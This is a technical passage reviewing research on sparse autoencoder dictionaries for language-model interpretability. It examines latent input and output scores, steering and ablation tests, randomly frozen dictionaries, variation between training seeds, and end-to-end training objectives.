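The output score requires an intervention. They ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increased the latent by ten times the largest activation of any latent on that prompt. They then found the token in $\ell$ that the model ranked highest, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and computed

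$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}},$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With about 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary, the factor in brackets is 0.996 even at rank 1,000. The output score is therefore close to the increase in probability of the most likely token on the list.

Two latents from Gemma-2-2B show the difference. One, in layer 8, has forms of the word "primary" on its list, an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it did not make the model write "primary", and strong steering made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, has forms of "hair" on its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

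Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were usually high and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Few latents scored high on both. Those that did often promoted words that commonly appear with the top word on their list. One latent had forms of "contact" at the top of its list and made the model repeat "lenses".

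A latent can have a low output score and still affect the output. The "primary" latent had a clear effect, but "school" was not on its list. Likewise, a latent that detects legal writing in general could have a low input score because no particular word activates it. Latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures, so these scores don't show what those latents do.

Selecting latents by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues had the steered model generate up to 20 tokens and counted how many were in $\ell$. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Dropping random latents instead made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether amplifying the latent promotes tokens from the same list.

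A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods in which a language model judges whether the text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the SAE scores published with the benchmark, but their own run without any selection also beat those scores. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average of that run from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (1.9 times as high) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (1.2 times). The selection also drops concepts whose latent scores below this threshold, without finding a better latent for them, so the higher average covers an easier set of concepts.

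*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the latents whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. It finds that latents with directions similar to a probe's tend to steer about equally well. This need not conflict with the truth experiments in Gemma, where alignment with a probe poorly predicted the effect of ablation, because steering can add a latent's direction even when the latent is inactive, while ablation can only remove an active latent.

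### Reading a latent from the weights

The input score uses an output projection to recognise input tokens. This can work because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score the next token. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices. Liu and Deng compared the two kinds of model by analysing each latent's weights, without running any text through the model.

For latent $j$, let $u_j$ be the encoder weights that determine when it is active. If $E$ and $U$ contain one row per token for the model's input and output matrices, then

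$$\text{input scores} = E\,u_j, \qquad \text{output scores} = U\,\mathrm{norm}(d_j),$$

where norm is the model's final normalisation. The input scores estimate which tokens activate the latent, and the output scores estimate which tokens it promotes. Liu and Deng called a latent semantic if its highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling, had similar vectors and stood out clearly from the rest.

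By output scores, about a quarter of the latents in the two Gemma 2 models were semantic (24.0% and 25.6%), with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. Input scores gave a similar pattern. In Llama, however, the share by output scores was near zero in the first layers and above 50% in the last, while the share by input scores started very high and became negligible after the first third of the model. An input score that relies on the output matrix, like that of Arad and colleagues, would probably miss most of the early latents in Llama.

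Liu and Deng also looked for effects on attention by multiplying $d_j$ by the query and key matrices of each attention head in the next layer. This estimates whether the latent changes what its position attends to, or how strongly other positions attend to it. A latent can affect attention without pointing towards any recognisable word. In the Gemma models, non-semantic latents generally had stronger links to attention, which may explain why some middle-layer latents had two low scores.

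Both kinds of prediction were tested by ablation. Removing a semantic latent changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic latent in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents. Removing latents with specialised query roles changed attention at least 43 times as much as removing comparison latents, and removing those with specialised key roles changed it at least 9 times as much (both ratios are medians).

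The ablations confirm that these weights affect the computation in the predicted way. But each test used the prompt on which the latent was most active, where ablation removes the most, and measured the token or attention head already identified from the weights. The latent may also have effects elsewhere, and its typical effect on ordinary text is probably smaller.

### Latents for a single token

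Labels should be most reliable for latents that correspond to one word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied such latents in several models and three families of SAE: Google's GemmaScope, LlamaScope, and BatchTopK dictionaries from the research community. For the ablations, they selected latents whose decoder direction was much closer to one token's vector than to any other's. They removed each latent wherever it was active in ordinary web text and measured the change in that token's logit. The controls were other latents from the same dictionary with similar activation strength.

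The ablation lowered the token's logit significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 layers. In the table, "still readable" is the percentage of latents for which the token kept roughly the same logit-lens rank at the same layer after the ablation.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Mean logit change, first quarter of layers | Mean logit change, last quarter | Still readable (%) |
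|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.020 | −0.262 | 70.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.006 | −0.182 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | – | – | 62.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.010 | −0.043 | 90.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.070 | −0.229 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | – | – | 97.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | – | – | 95.5 |

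The effects are small, although Cho and colleagues call the latents causally necessary. If the other logits stay the same, a change of −0.262 in the token's logit lowers its odds by 23%, and a change of −0.020 lowers them by 2%. The model can still predict the token without the latent. Small effects can be significant in every layer because the test measures only whether the drop is larger than for the controls.

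The choice of output also makes early latents look less important than they may be. A latent that detects "primary" is active on that word, but the word is seldom repeated immediately. Ablating the latent could make "school" less likely and still leave the measured logit, that of "primary", almost unchanged. Cho and colleagues found that removing early latents had 4 to 16 times the total effect on later layers' readouts that removing late latents had. More layers follow an early ablation, which may account for some of the difference.

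Results can differ between dictionaries even when the language model is the same. In Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK latents had a significant effect in twice as many layers as GemmaScope latents, and their tokens remained readable less often after ablation. Tokens may stay readable because another latent or the reconstruction error carries the same information. The LlamaScope figures are harder to interpret because the table includes that family only for Llama-based models, so their high readability could come from the dictionary, the language model or both.

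### The same ablation in many contexts

An average logit change for one token doesn't show whether a latent does the same thing every time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to measure this across the whole vocabulary. They applied it to three SAE designs, each with about 65,000 latents, trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each latent, the method works as follows:

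1. Find up to 64 contexts in which latent $j$ is active. In each, encode the activation $h$ and compute its reconstruction $\hat h$.
2. Run the rest of the model from $\hat h$, and then again from $\hat h - z_j d_j$, which is the reconstruction without the latent.
3. Subtract the next-token logits of the first run from those of the second. The result, $\Delta$, has one number for every token in the vocabulary. The vectors from all contexts form a cloud.
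4. Divide each $\Delta$ by its length, so that only its direction remains, and compute the cosine between every pair of directions.
5. Label the cloud with the most specific shape that fits.

The baseline is the reconstruction because the original activation also contains the reconstruction error, $e = h - \hat h$. Comparing the ablated reconstruction with the original activation would give a difference of

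$$(\hat h - z_j d_j) - h = -z_j d_j - e .$$

The error $e$ is the same whichever latent the experimenter removes, and it may be larger than the latent's own contribution. If the baseline run also uses the reconstruction, the two runs differ only by $-z_j d_j$, but later layers then receive $\hat h$, which the model never produces in normal use. The experimenter can instead keep $e$ in both runs, as in the usual ablation formula. Both approaches remove the same vector, but the removal can have different effects because later layers are nonlinear.

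Removing a latent always changes the activation along the same direction, $d_j$, by an amount that varies with $z_j$. Any variation in the direction of $\Delta$ therefore comes from the rest of the model, which combines this change with the other information in the context.

If the average cosine between the effects is high, the cloud is a directed ray, so removing the latent pushes the logits in nearly the same direction every time. If half the effects point one way and half the opposite way, the average is about zero even though they all lie on one line, so this case has a separate test. Further tests check for several distinct directions, for a subspace of at most eight dimensions, and for a stable average with low-dimensional variation around it. Clouds that spread over too many dimensions are labeled diffuse, and clouds that fit none of these descriptions get no label. Latents with fewer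 than eight usable contexts are excluded before the tests.

### RAVEL and the copying tasks

Hoang and colleagues expected the shape to depend on whether a latent stands for particular information, such as a country, or helps with an operation whose result depends on the prompt. They call the first kind value-like and the second pointer-like, after the programming terms for a stored value and the address where a value is found.

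Value-like latents were found with RAVEL, a test of whether one fact about an entity can change while others stay the same. The model completes "The city of Paris is located in the country of" with "France". The experimenter then copies selected latents from a run about Tokyo into the run about Paris. Ideally the answer changes to "Japan", while answers about other attributes of Paris, such as its language, stay the same. A training procedure searches for a small set of latents that achieves this. Dictionaries with frozen random parts have done comparably well at causal editing, so success does not show that the dictionary learned meaningful latents.

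For pointer-like latents, Hoang and colleagues used tasks in which the prompt supplies the answer. In literal sequence copying, a string of random words contains a pattern followed by a target word. The pattern appears again at the end, and the model must repeat the target. In another task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of random words, and the model must find which group appears in a new list. A third task uses made-up rules, such as "Every storpist is a stopin". The fourth, translating single words from examples, also requires knowledge from training, so they class it as mixed.

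The selected latents were active at the last position on at least 90% of the examples, and on at least 90% of the questions in at least 90% of the prompt templates. Between 4 and 78 latents met these criteria, depending on the task and dictionary. Ablating each set together lowered accuracy more than ablating control latents with similar activity. For example, removing nine latents from the TopK dictionary lowered accuracy on the word-group task from 100% to 18.4%, compared with an average of 93.6% for the controls. Removing five ReLU latents on the copying task lowered accuracy only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3%. These results are for whole sets, so some individual latents may contribute nothing.

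The table shows the percentage of analysed latents with each effect shape. The pointer-like rows combine the four tasks and count a latent once for each task it was selected for. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents active, and Matryoshka SAEs train smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

| Latents | SAE design | Number | Single direction | Other structure | Diffuse | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
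| Value-like | ReLU | 7,715 | 0.1 | 14.1 | 24.1 | 61.7 |
| Value-like | TopK | 1,167 | 1.2 | 37.3 | 23.7 | 37.8 |
| Value-like | Matryoshka | 1,750 | 0.3 | 30.5 | 25.8 | 43.4 |
| Pointer-like | ReLU | 135 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 21.5 | 77.8 |
| Pointer-like | TopK | 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 |
| Pointer-like | Matryoshka | 54 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 48.1 | 46.3 |

Hoang and colleagues emphasise that pointer-like effects are overwhelmingly diffuse. Of the 239 pointer-like cases, 80 received a label, and 74 of those were diffuse. The other 159 received no label, so fewer than a third of all pointer-like cases are known to be diffuse. Effects with a single direction were rare among both pointer-like cases (3 of 239) and value-like cases (25 of 10,632). The two groups differ mainly in how often the effects had some other low-dimensional structure.

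How the latents were selected probably contributes to that difference. A pointer-like latent had to be active in nearly every example, and the examples had many different answers, while a latent from the RAVEL set could be active only for cities in one country, where the answer is always the same. The comparison therefore doesn't separate a latent's function from the variety of contexts in which the experimenters tested it.

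### A stable role without a stable output direction

A simple model of copying shows how a latent can perform the same function every time but affect the logits differently. Suppose the target is equally likely to be any of $n$ words, and removing the latent lowers the target's logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. If the target is "apple", the change in the logits, $\Delta$, is −1 for "apple" and 0 for every other word. If the target is "car", the −1 is at "car" instead, so the cosine between the two changes is 0. A latent that always promotes "France" gives the same $\Delta$ in every context, so the cosine is 1.

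Averaging the effects doesn't reveal the latent's role either. In the copying case, the average $\Delta$ is $-1/n$ for every word. Lowering all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the average alone would suggest that the latent does nothing. The change in the correct word's logit is −1 in every context, but choosing to measure it requires knowing, or guessing, that the latent is related to copying.

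In the same example, a diffuse cloud does not rule out steering with a fixed vector. Hoang and colleagues suggest that a fixed vector may not be enough to control copying, and one could not make the model output "apple" in every context through this latent. But to strengthen copying itself, the effect on the logits should vary with the word in the prompt, and adding the same $d_j$ each time might work. Their experiments measured removal and did not test this.

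### Concepts that look separate and do not move separately

A latent that has the same effect in every context may still affect several concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* using artificial sentences in which they controlled voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and topic (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations that these sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

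The dictionaries separated the concepts well when measured by correlation. Most latents were sensitive to only one concept, although each concept took at least ten latents to capture before adding more brought diminishing returns. If sensitivity to a concept implied control over it, steering with one of these latents should have changed only that concept.

For each concept value, such as "positive", Mueller and colleagues chose the latent with the strongest attribution to a probe for that value at the model's last layer. They set the latent to five times its maximum activation and recorded how all the final probes changed. Selectivity compares the intended effect with the total of the unintended ones:

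$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{\lvert\text{effect of latent } i \text{ on concept } i\rvert}{\sum_j \lvert\text{effect of latent } i \text{ on unrelated concept } j\rvert}.$$

The intended concept usually became stronger, but average selectivity was only 0.25 to 0.33 when the concepts were nearly uncorrelated in the SAE's training data. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. That total covers several concept values. If there were eight unrelated values, each would change half as much as the target on average. The most selective latents scored between 0.74 and 1.21, depending on the model and SAE.

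When Mueller and colleagues steered with two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects ($R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00). Effects can add in this way even when the concepts are not independent, because each latent may change both concepts. For example, if one latent raises the score for positive sentiment by 2 and the score for past tense by 1, and another raises them by 1 and 2, steering with both raises each score by 3.

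Because the sentences were artificial, the SAE could not have learned the side effects from correlations in its own training data. The language models had learned from ordinary text, however, and may have kept associations from it. The effects were also measured with probes at the last layer, at an activation far above the normal range, so the amount of interference in the text itself could be different.

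## Dictionaries with random parts that pass the standard tests

Readable latents, good probing scores and successful edits are evidence for a dictionary only if a bad dictionary would do worse. To check this, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on artificial activations with known true features. They also compared ordinary SAEs for real language models with versions in which part of the dictionary stayed random or nearly random.

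### Recovering known features

The artificial activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, each with its own random direction $f_i$. Every activation was a weighted sum

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i ,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and otherwise 0, and $c_i$ is a random strength. About 20 features were active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its size and sparsity were both correct. The researchers then found the decoder direction closest to each true feature.

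In one version, all features had the same probability, 0.00625. Three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. They were BatchTopK (which keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of inputs), JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it fixes the number of active latents for every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

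In the other version, the probabilities ranged from about 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 16, since features in real models also differ greatly in frequency. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

These percentages make the failure look worse than it is. The features' probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale covering 4.3 powers of ten, so the most frequent fraction $q$ of the features accounts for roughly $1 - 10^{-4.3q}$ of all activations. The top 8% account for 55% and the top 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE therefore gains very little reconstruction accuracy by learning the rarest features. The version with equal probabilities is stronger evidence that an SAE can reconstruct well while learning the wrong directions, because it has no rare features.

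Explained variance can still help compare dictionary designs. Korznikov and colleagues also tested four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, and measured recovery as the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent. With 20 active latents, explained variance and recovery ranked the four designs in the same order, from TopK (0.90 explained variance and 0.64 recovery) down to Matryoshka (0.77 and 0.31). But an explained variance of 0.77 would have been a poor reason to trust the Matryoshka latents.

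### Freezing part of the dictionary

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model. For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues instead limited what the dictionary could learn. An SAE's encoder weights determine when each latent is active, and its decoder directions determine what each latent adds to the reconstruction. They trained three restricted versions:

- The **frozen decoder** keeps every direction at its random starting value, and training adjusts the encoder.
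- The **soft-frozen decoder** lets each direction move, but its cosine with the random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- The **frozen encoder** keeps the encoder weights at their random starting values, and training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The main comparison used dictionaries with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 200 latents, and a separate copy used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. For sparse probing, the researchers selected the one or five latents that best separated examples of a concept from other examples, then trained a classifier on those latents alone. The causal editing test, RAVEL, swaps latents between runs to change one fact about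 an entity. The table gives BatchTopK results, averaged over three training runs except for interpretability, which comes from one.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
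| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | – | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's headline comparisons between restricted and trained SAEs are 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability (the main text gives 0.88 for the restricted version), 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Each comparison uses the restricted version that did best on that test, so the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. Neither version matches the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder in the table isn't completely random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

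They repeated the comparisons at layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, and with JumpReLU. In all 30 comparisons between a trained and a restricted SAE, the trained one had significantly higher explained variance. It was significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 of the 30 and at editing in 20. With only three runs per dictionary, the lack of a significant difference in the other cases is weak evidence that the dictionaries are equally good.

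The editing scores from the two additional layers are hard to interpret. RAVEL averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves other facts, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. At these layers every dictionary, trained or restricted, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. One restricted dictionary for Llama scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and classified concepts at chance. The evidence about editing therefore comes mainly from layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained SAE clearly did better than an edit with no effect.

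### What a soft-frozen dictionary can still learn

The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE there even though its directions had to stay close to random ones. Korznikov and colleagues chose this restriction after observing the training of a JumpReLU SAE. After 5% of training, its explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder directions had barely moved. They calculate that the chance that any permitted direction coincides with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, and infer that the soft-frozen decoder must work by combining nearly random directions.

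But a cosine of 0.8 leaves considerable freedom. If $r$ is the starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, the decoder can learn

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u .$$

The activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between a random $r$ and any given feature is typically about 0.02. Training can make $u$ almost exactly the feature's direction, which gives the latent a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. That would fall short of the 0.8 used in the synthetic test, but it is nearly thirty times the typical value for a random direction.

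A group of latents can match the feature more closely than any one of them does. Suppose an edit adds 25 such latents at equal strength, each with a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, and their random parts are independent. Their contributions along the feature add up to $25 \times 0.6 = 15$, while the random parts combine into a vector of length about $0.8 \times \sqrt{25} = 4$. The total has a cosine of about 0.97 with the feature. RAVEL edits use sets of latents, so they could succeed in this way.

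Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter restrictions. The last row below shows their frozen decoder, whose directions are drawn uniformly at random, as are the starting directions in the other rows.

| Minimum cosine with starting direction | Largest possible cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
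| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

They describe probing and editing as largely stable across the three soft restrictions, and those differences are within the variation between runs. But the frozen decoder's editing score is much lower, which suggests that even a little freedom in the decoder directions helps editing. Its probing score does not drop similarly, probably because probing depends only on when latents are active, and training adjusted the encoder in every row.

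The interpretability score also doesn't depend on the decoder, which determines what a latent writes back into the model, so it is not very surprising that soft-frozen latents were readable. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7, so the score does detect whether the encoder has learned anything.

Near-equal scores cast more doubt on the tests than on the dictionaries. If nearly random directions score 0.73 and trained ones 0.72, the editing score is no reason to prefer the trained directions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong either. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. A successful edit shows that a set of directions can change the output as intended. Many different sets can do that, so success is not evidence that the dictionary has found the units the model computes with.

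If these tests can't distinguish good directions from nearly random ones, they also couldn't have shown that TopK had recovered more of Gemma's features. This undermines Korznikov and colleagues' inference that TopK's advantage on synthetic data was an artefact of the simplified setup, which they drew because restricted versions of TopK came close to the trained version on Gemma.

### Latents that match a property but have no effect

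Even when a latent has a clear meaning, changing it may do nothing. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers with 128-dimensional activations on three artificial languages. One consisted of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its arguments. To complete a sequence correctly, the model has to track how many more expressions the sequence needs.

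An SAE trained on the first layer's output had a latent that was active exactly when one more expression was needed. Menon and colleagues set this latent to its largest absolute value, to zero and to minus its largest value while the model completed unfinished sequences. In the four examples they report, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the model produced the correct number at every setting. They also varied a latent that was active only on adjectives in a model of simple English sentences, but this did not visibly change the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences.

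The model needs the count of missing expressions because the count determines when a sequence can end. Menon and colleagues passed only the SAE's reconstruction to the second layer, so either other latents carried the count or the second layer recomputed it from the tokens. Their result is evidence that the model didn't depend on this latent, but the model could still have counted without it.

They also found that a dictionary's quality depended heavily on how they trained it. With no normalisation, 92% of the sentences the English model generated were still grammatical when they replaced the activation with a TopK SAE's reconstruction. When they normalised both the SAE's input and its reconstruction, 0.4% of the sentences were grammatical.

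A different mismatch appears in Bal (2026), *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. Bal trained a toy model to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, and the model represented 22 of them well. He then trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each, a good one with 4 active at a time and a deliberately poor one with 13. For each of the 22 features, he found the latent whose decoder direction was closest to the feature's and ablated it on inputs that contained only that feature.

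In the good SAE, all 22 features had a matching latent with a cosine of at least 0.90, but two of these latents were never active when their feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active. Those 17 are 77% of all 22 features, but the paper's abstract describes them as up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. After retraining both SAEs with a reproducible procedure, he found inactive matches for 2 of the 22 features that passed in the good SAE and 3 of the 18 that passed in the poor one.

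The two failures in the good SAE occurred because the toy model stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, $f$ and $-f$, and the SAE learned one latent for both, with $d = f$. If the encoder uses the same direction, the latent's activation is $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(f\cdot h)$. This is 1 when the first feature is present ($h = f$) and 0 when the second is present ($h = -f$), so ablating the latent has no effect in the second case. Bal followed common practice and ignored the sign of the cosine, which made −1 count as a perfect match. Checking the sign would have revealed the problem without an intervention.

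The same latent could still steer the second feature, because adding a negative multiple of $d$ strongly increased that feature's output and changed other outputs little. An experimenter who tried only ablation would have called the direction useless.

Bal repeated the audit on one layer of GPT-2 small with 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a latent that passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven latents was never active on its concept. Seven latents are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

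### Fifteen dictionaries for the same activations

If a dictionary found the features that a model uses, retraining the dictionary should give similar results. The clearest test of this with an intervention used AION-1, a transformer trained on images, spectra and catalogue data from sky surveys. The version tested has 314 million parameters. One of its inputs is a map that marks where the survey software detected an object. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) moved the marked region by 25 pixels without changing the image, and the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness typically fell by 79%.

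Kendiukhov then steered the model at the sixth of its twelve encoder layers to restore the estimate, and measured recovery as the share of the lost brightness that returned. The simplest steering vector was the mean activation with the correct map minus the mean with the displaced one. For each dictionary, Kendiukhov built a vector from latents that were much more active with the correct map, and gave every vector the same length.

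The table shows percent recovery for 15 BatchTopK dictionaries. They differ in the number of latents, the number active at once and, in the middle column, the random seed that sets the starting weights.

| Latents | 16 active | 32 active, three seeds | 64 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 38.7 | 62.8, 63.9, 45.5 | 63.0 |
| 8,192 | 37.4 | 31.5, 26.0, 34.2 | 53.5 |
| 32,768 | 74.7 | 54.2, 69.7, 52.2 | 36.4 |

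The difference in means recovered 64.3% and a random vector 13.4%. All 15 dictionaries beat the random vector, but only two beat the difference in means. A researcher who had trained only the dictionary in the bottom left corner would have concluded that SAEs outperform the simple difference in means, while most of the others would have led to the opposite conclusion. Changing only the seed changed recovery by up to 18.4 percentage points.

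Reconstruction error did not help in choosing among the 15 dictionaries. The one with the lowest error recovered 53.5%, and the one that steered best had the highest error. Higher error went with slightly better steering (a correlation of about 0.33), but this could easily be chance in so small a sample.

This result comes from one specialised model, at one layer, with 192 test objects. Kendiukhov chose latents by how their activity differed, not by their measured effects, so a low score may reflect a bad choice of latents from a good dictionary. The training also wasn't exactly repeatable on the hardware used, so some of the variation between seeds would have occurred even with the same seed. Either source of variation is still a reason for someone using a dictionary to test more than one training run.

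### Features of the data and features of the model

Retraining may not solve a more basic problem, which is that a dictionary trained on one layer's activations describes patterns in those activations, and some of the patterns may come from the data and play no part in the model's computation. Suppose a model takes two numbers as input and processes them independently, but every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The activations will trace out that curve too. A sparse dictionary could learn latents for many short pieces of it, each active on a recognisable set of inputs, even though the model doesn't use the relationship between the numbers.

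The dictionary may also divide the right information into the wrong units. For example, activations might represent a square or circle that is either red or blue, and later layers might read colour and shape separately. The dictionary could use one latent for each colour and one for each shape, so that two are active on every input. Or it could use one latent for each combination, such as "red square", so that only one is active. Both can reconstruct the activation exactly, so a penalty on the number of active latents favours the combinations.

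The penalty can also favour separate latents. If $k$ properties of each type are active at once, and every pairing across the two types counts as a combination, the separate description needs $2k$ active latents and the combined one needs $k^2$. The combined description uses fewer latents when $k = 1$ (1 against 2), but the separate description uses fewer when $k = 3$ (6 against 9). The penalty does not depend on which description the later layers use in either case.

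Intermediate calculations cause a similar problem. Ten neurons might together approximate $x^2$, with the next layer using only one weighted sum of their outputs. The other nine dimensions of their activations are by-products, but a dictionary trained on the ten neurons alone has no information about which combination the next layer uses. Some latents could seem related to the calculation without matching the quantity the model passes on.

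Researchers can ablate or steer the latents afterwards and keep the ones that behave as expected. This catches directions with no effect, such as those that the next layer doesn't read in the $x^2$ example. But it doesn't identify the model's own units, because a direction that is only close to the right one can still work. In the colour example, ablating "red square" would affect the output even though the model reads red and square separately. Ablating a latent for one piece of the unused curve would also affect the output, because that latent carries the two numbers, which the model does use.

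Defenders of dictionaries also argue that a description can be useful without matching the model's own units. To find how redness affects the output, someone can combine the effects of the "red square" and "red circle" latents. Critics answer that the same argument would justify using single neurons, whose values together contain all the information in a layer. The defenders' best response is that people can understand "red square" more easily than a list of neuron values. That is a good reason to use a dictionary for reading activations, but it weakens any claim that its latents are the model's components.

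Proponents of the argument about the data don't consider it decisive. The argument shows that one layer's activations can be insufficient, but not how often this matters in a trained language model. Using several layers helps only if the method accounts for how the model uses the information. For example, if a layer only rotates the unused curve, a dictionary trained to predict the layer's output from its input can still learn a latent for each piece.

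### Training a dictionary on the model's output

End-to-end dictionaries bring the later layers into the training objective. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, credit this kind of SAE to Braun and colleagues (2024). During training, the reconstruction $\hat h$ replaces the activation $h$, and the rest of the frozen model runs to the end. In its basic form, the loss is

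$$L_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid h)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid \hat h)\big) + \lambda\sum_j \lvert z_j\rvert ,$$

averaged over the training text. The first term measures how far the next-token probabilities move when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

This addresses the clearest failure of an ordinary dictionary. In the earlier example where the output was $10h_1$, a dictionary with one direction learned $h_2$ because it had nearly all the variance. A dictionary trained to preserve the output would learn $h_1$, since errors in $h_2$ would not affect the output. This training takes more computation because each step has to run the later layers and pass gradients back through them. In the implementation by Kaneko and colleagues, end-to-end training took more than three times as long as training an ordinary SAE, while their own method took about 1.5 times as long.

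The output term still depends on the latents only through their sum, $\hat h$. In the colour example, the separate and combined descriptions give the same $\hat h$ and the same next-token probabilities, so the output term is equal for both, and the sparsity penalty is again lower for "red square". In the curve example, the dictionary has to preserve both numbers because the model uses them, but the penalty can still be lower with one latent for each piece of the curve. Matching the output also doesn't require $\hat h$ to resemble $h$, so the later layers might reach the right probabilities through different computations.

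A latent's individual effect can also be misleading even when the latents' total effect is correct. Suppose the activation contributes 1 to some logit, and the dictionary represents this with two latents that contribute 5 and −4 and are always active together. The output is right on every input, but ablating the first latent lowers the logit by 5, five times the original contribution. The penalty in the formula discourages this cancellation because it grows with the size of both activations. A TopK dictionary limits how many latents can be active but doesn't penalize their size.

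Kaneko and colleagues tie the dictionaries at different layers together during training. They first train the final layer's latents to preserve the output distribution, then work backwards, training each layer's latents to predict the active latents of the next layer. Because the loss still compares whole sets of latents, they treat separate ablation and steering experiments as their main independent evidence. Menon and colleagues also tried to encourage causal effects during training, using relationships between tokens in the same sequence. They report that the resulting latents often had interpretable effects in their small models, and they call the method a proof of concept.

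Training could directly constrain what each latent does only by changing latents one at a time and comparing the resulting outputs with a target. Someone would therefore again have to know in advance which effects to look for.

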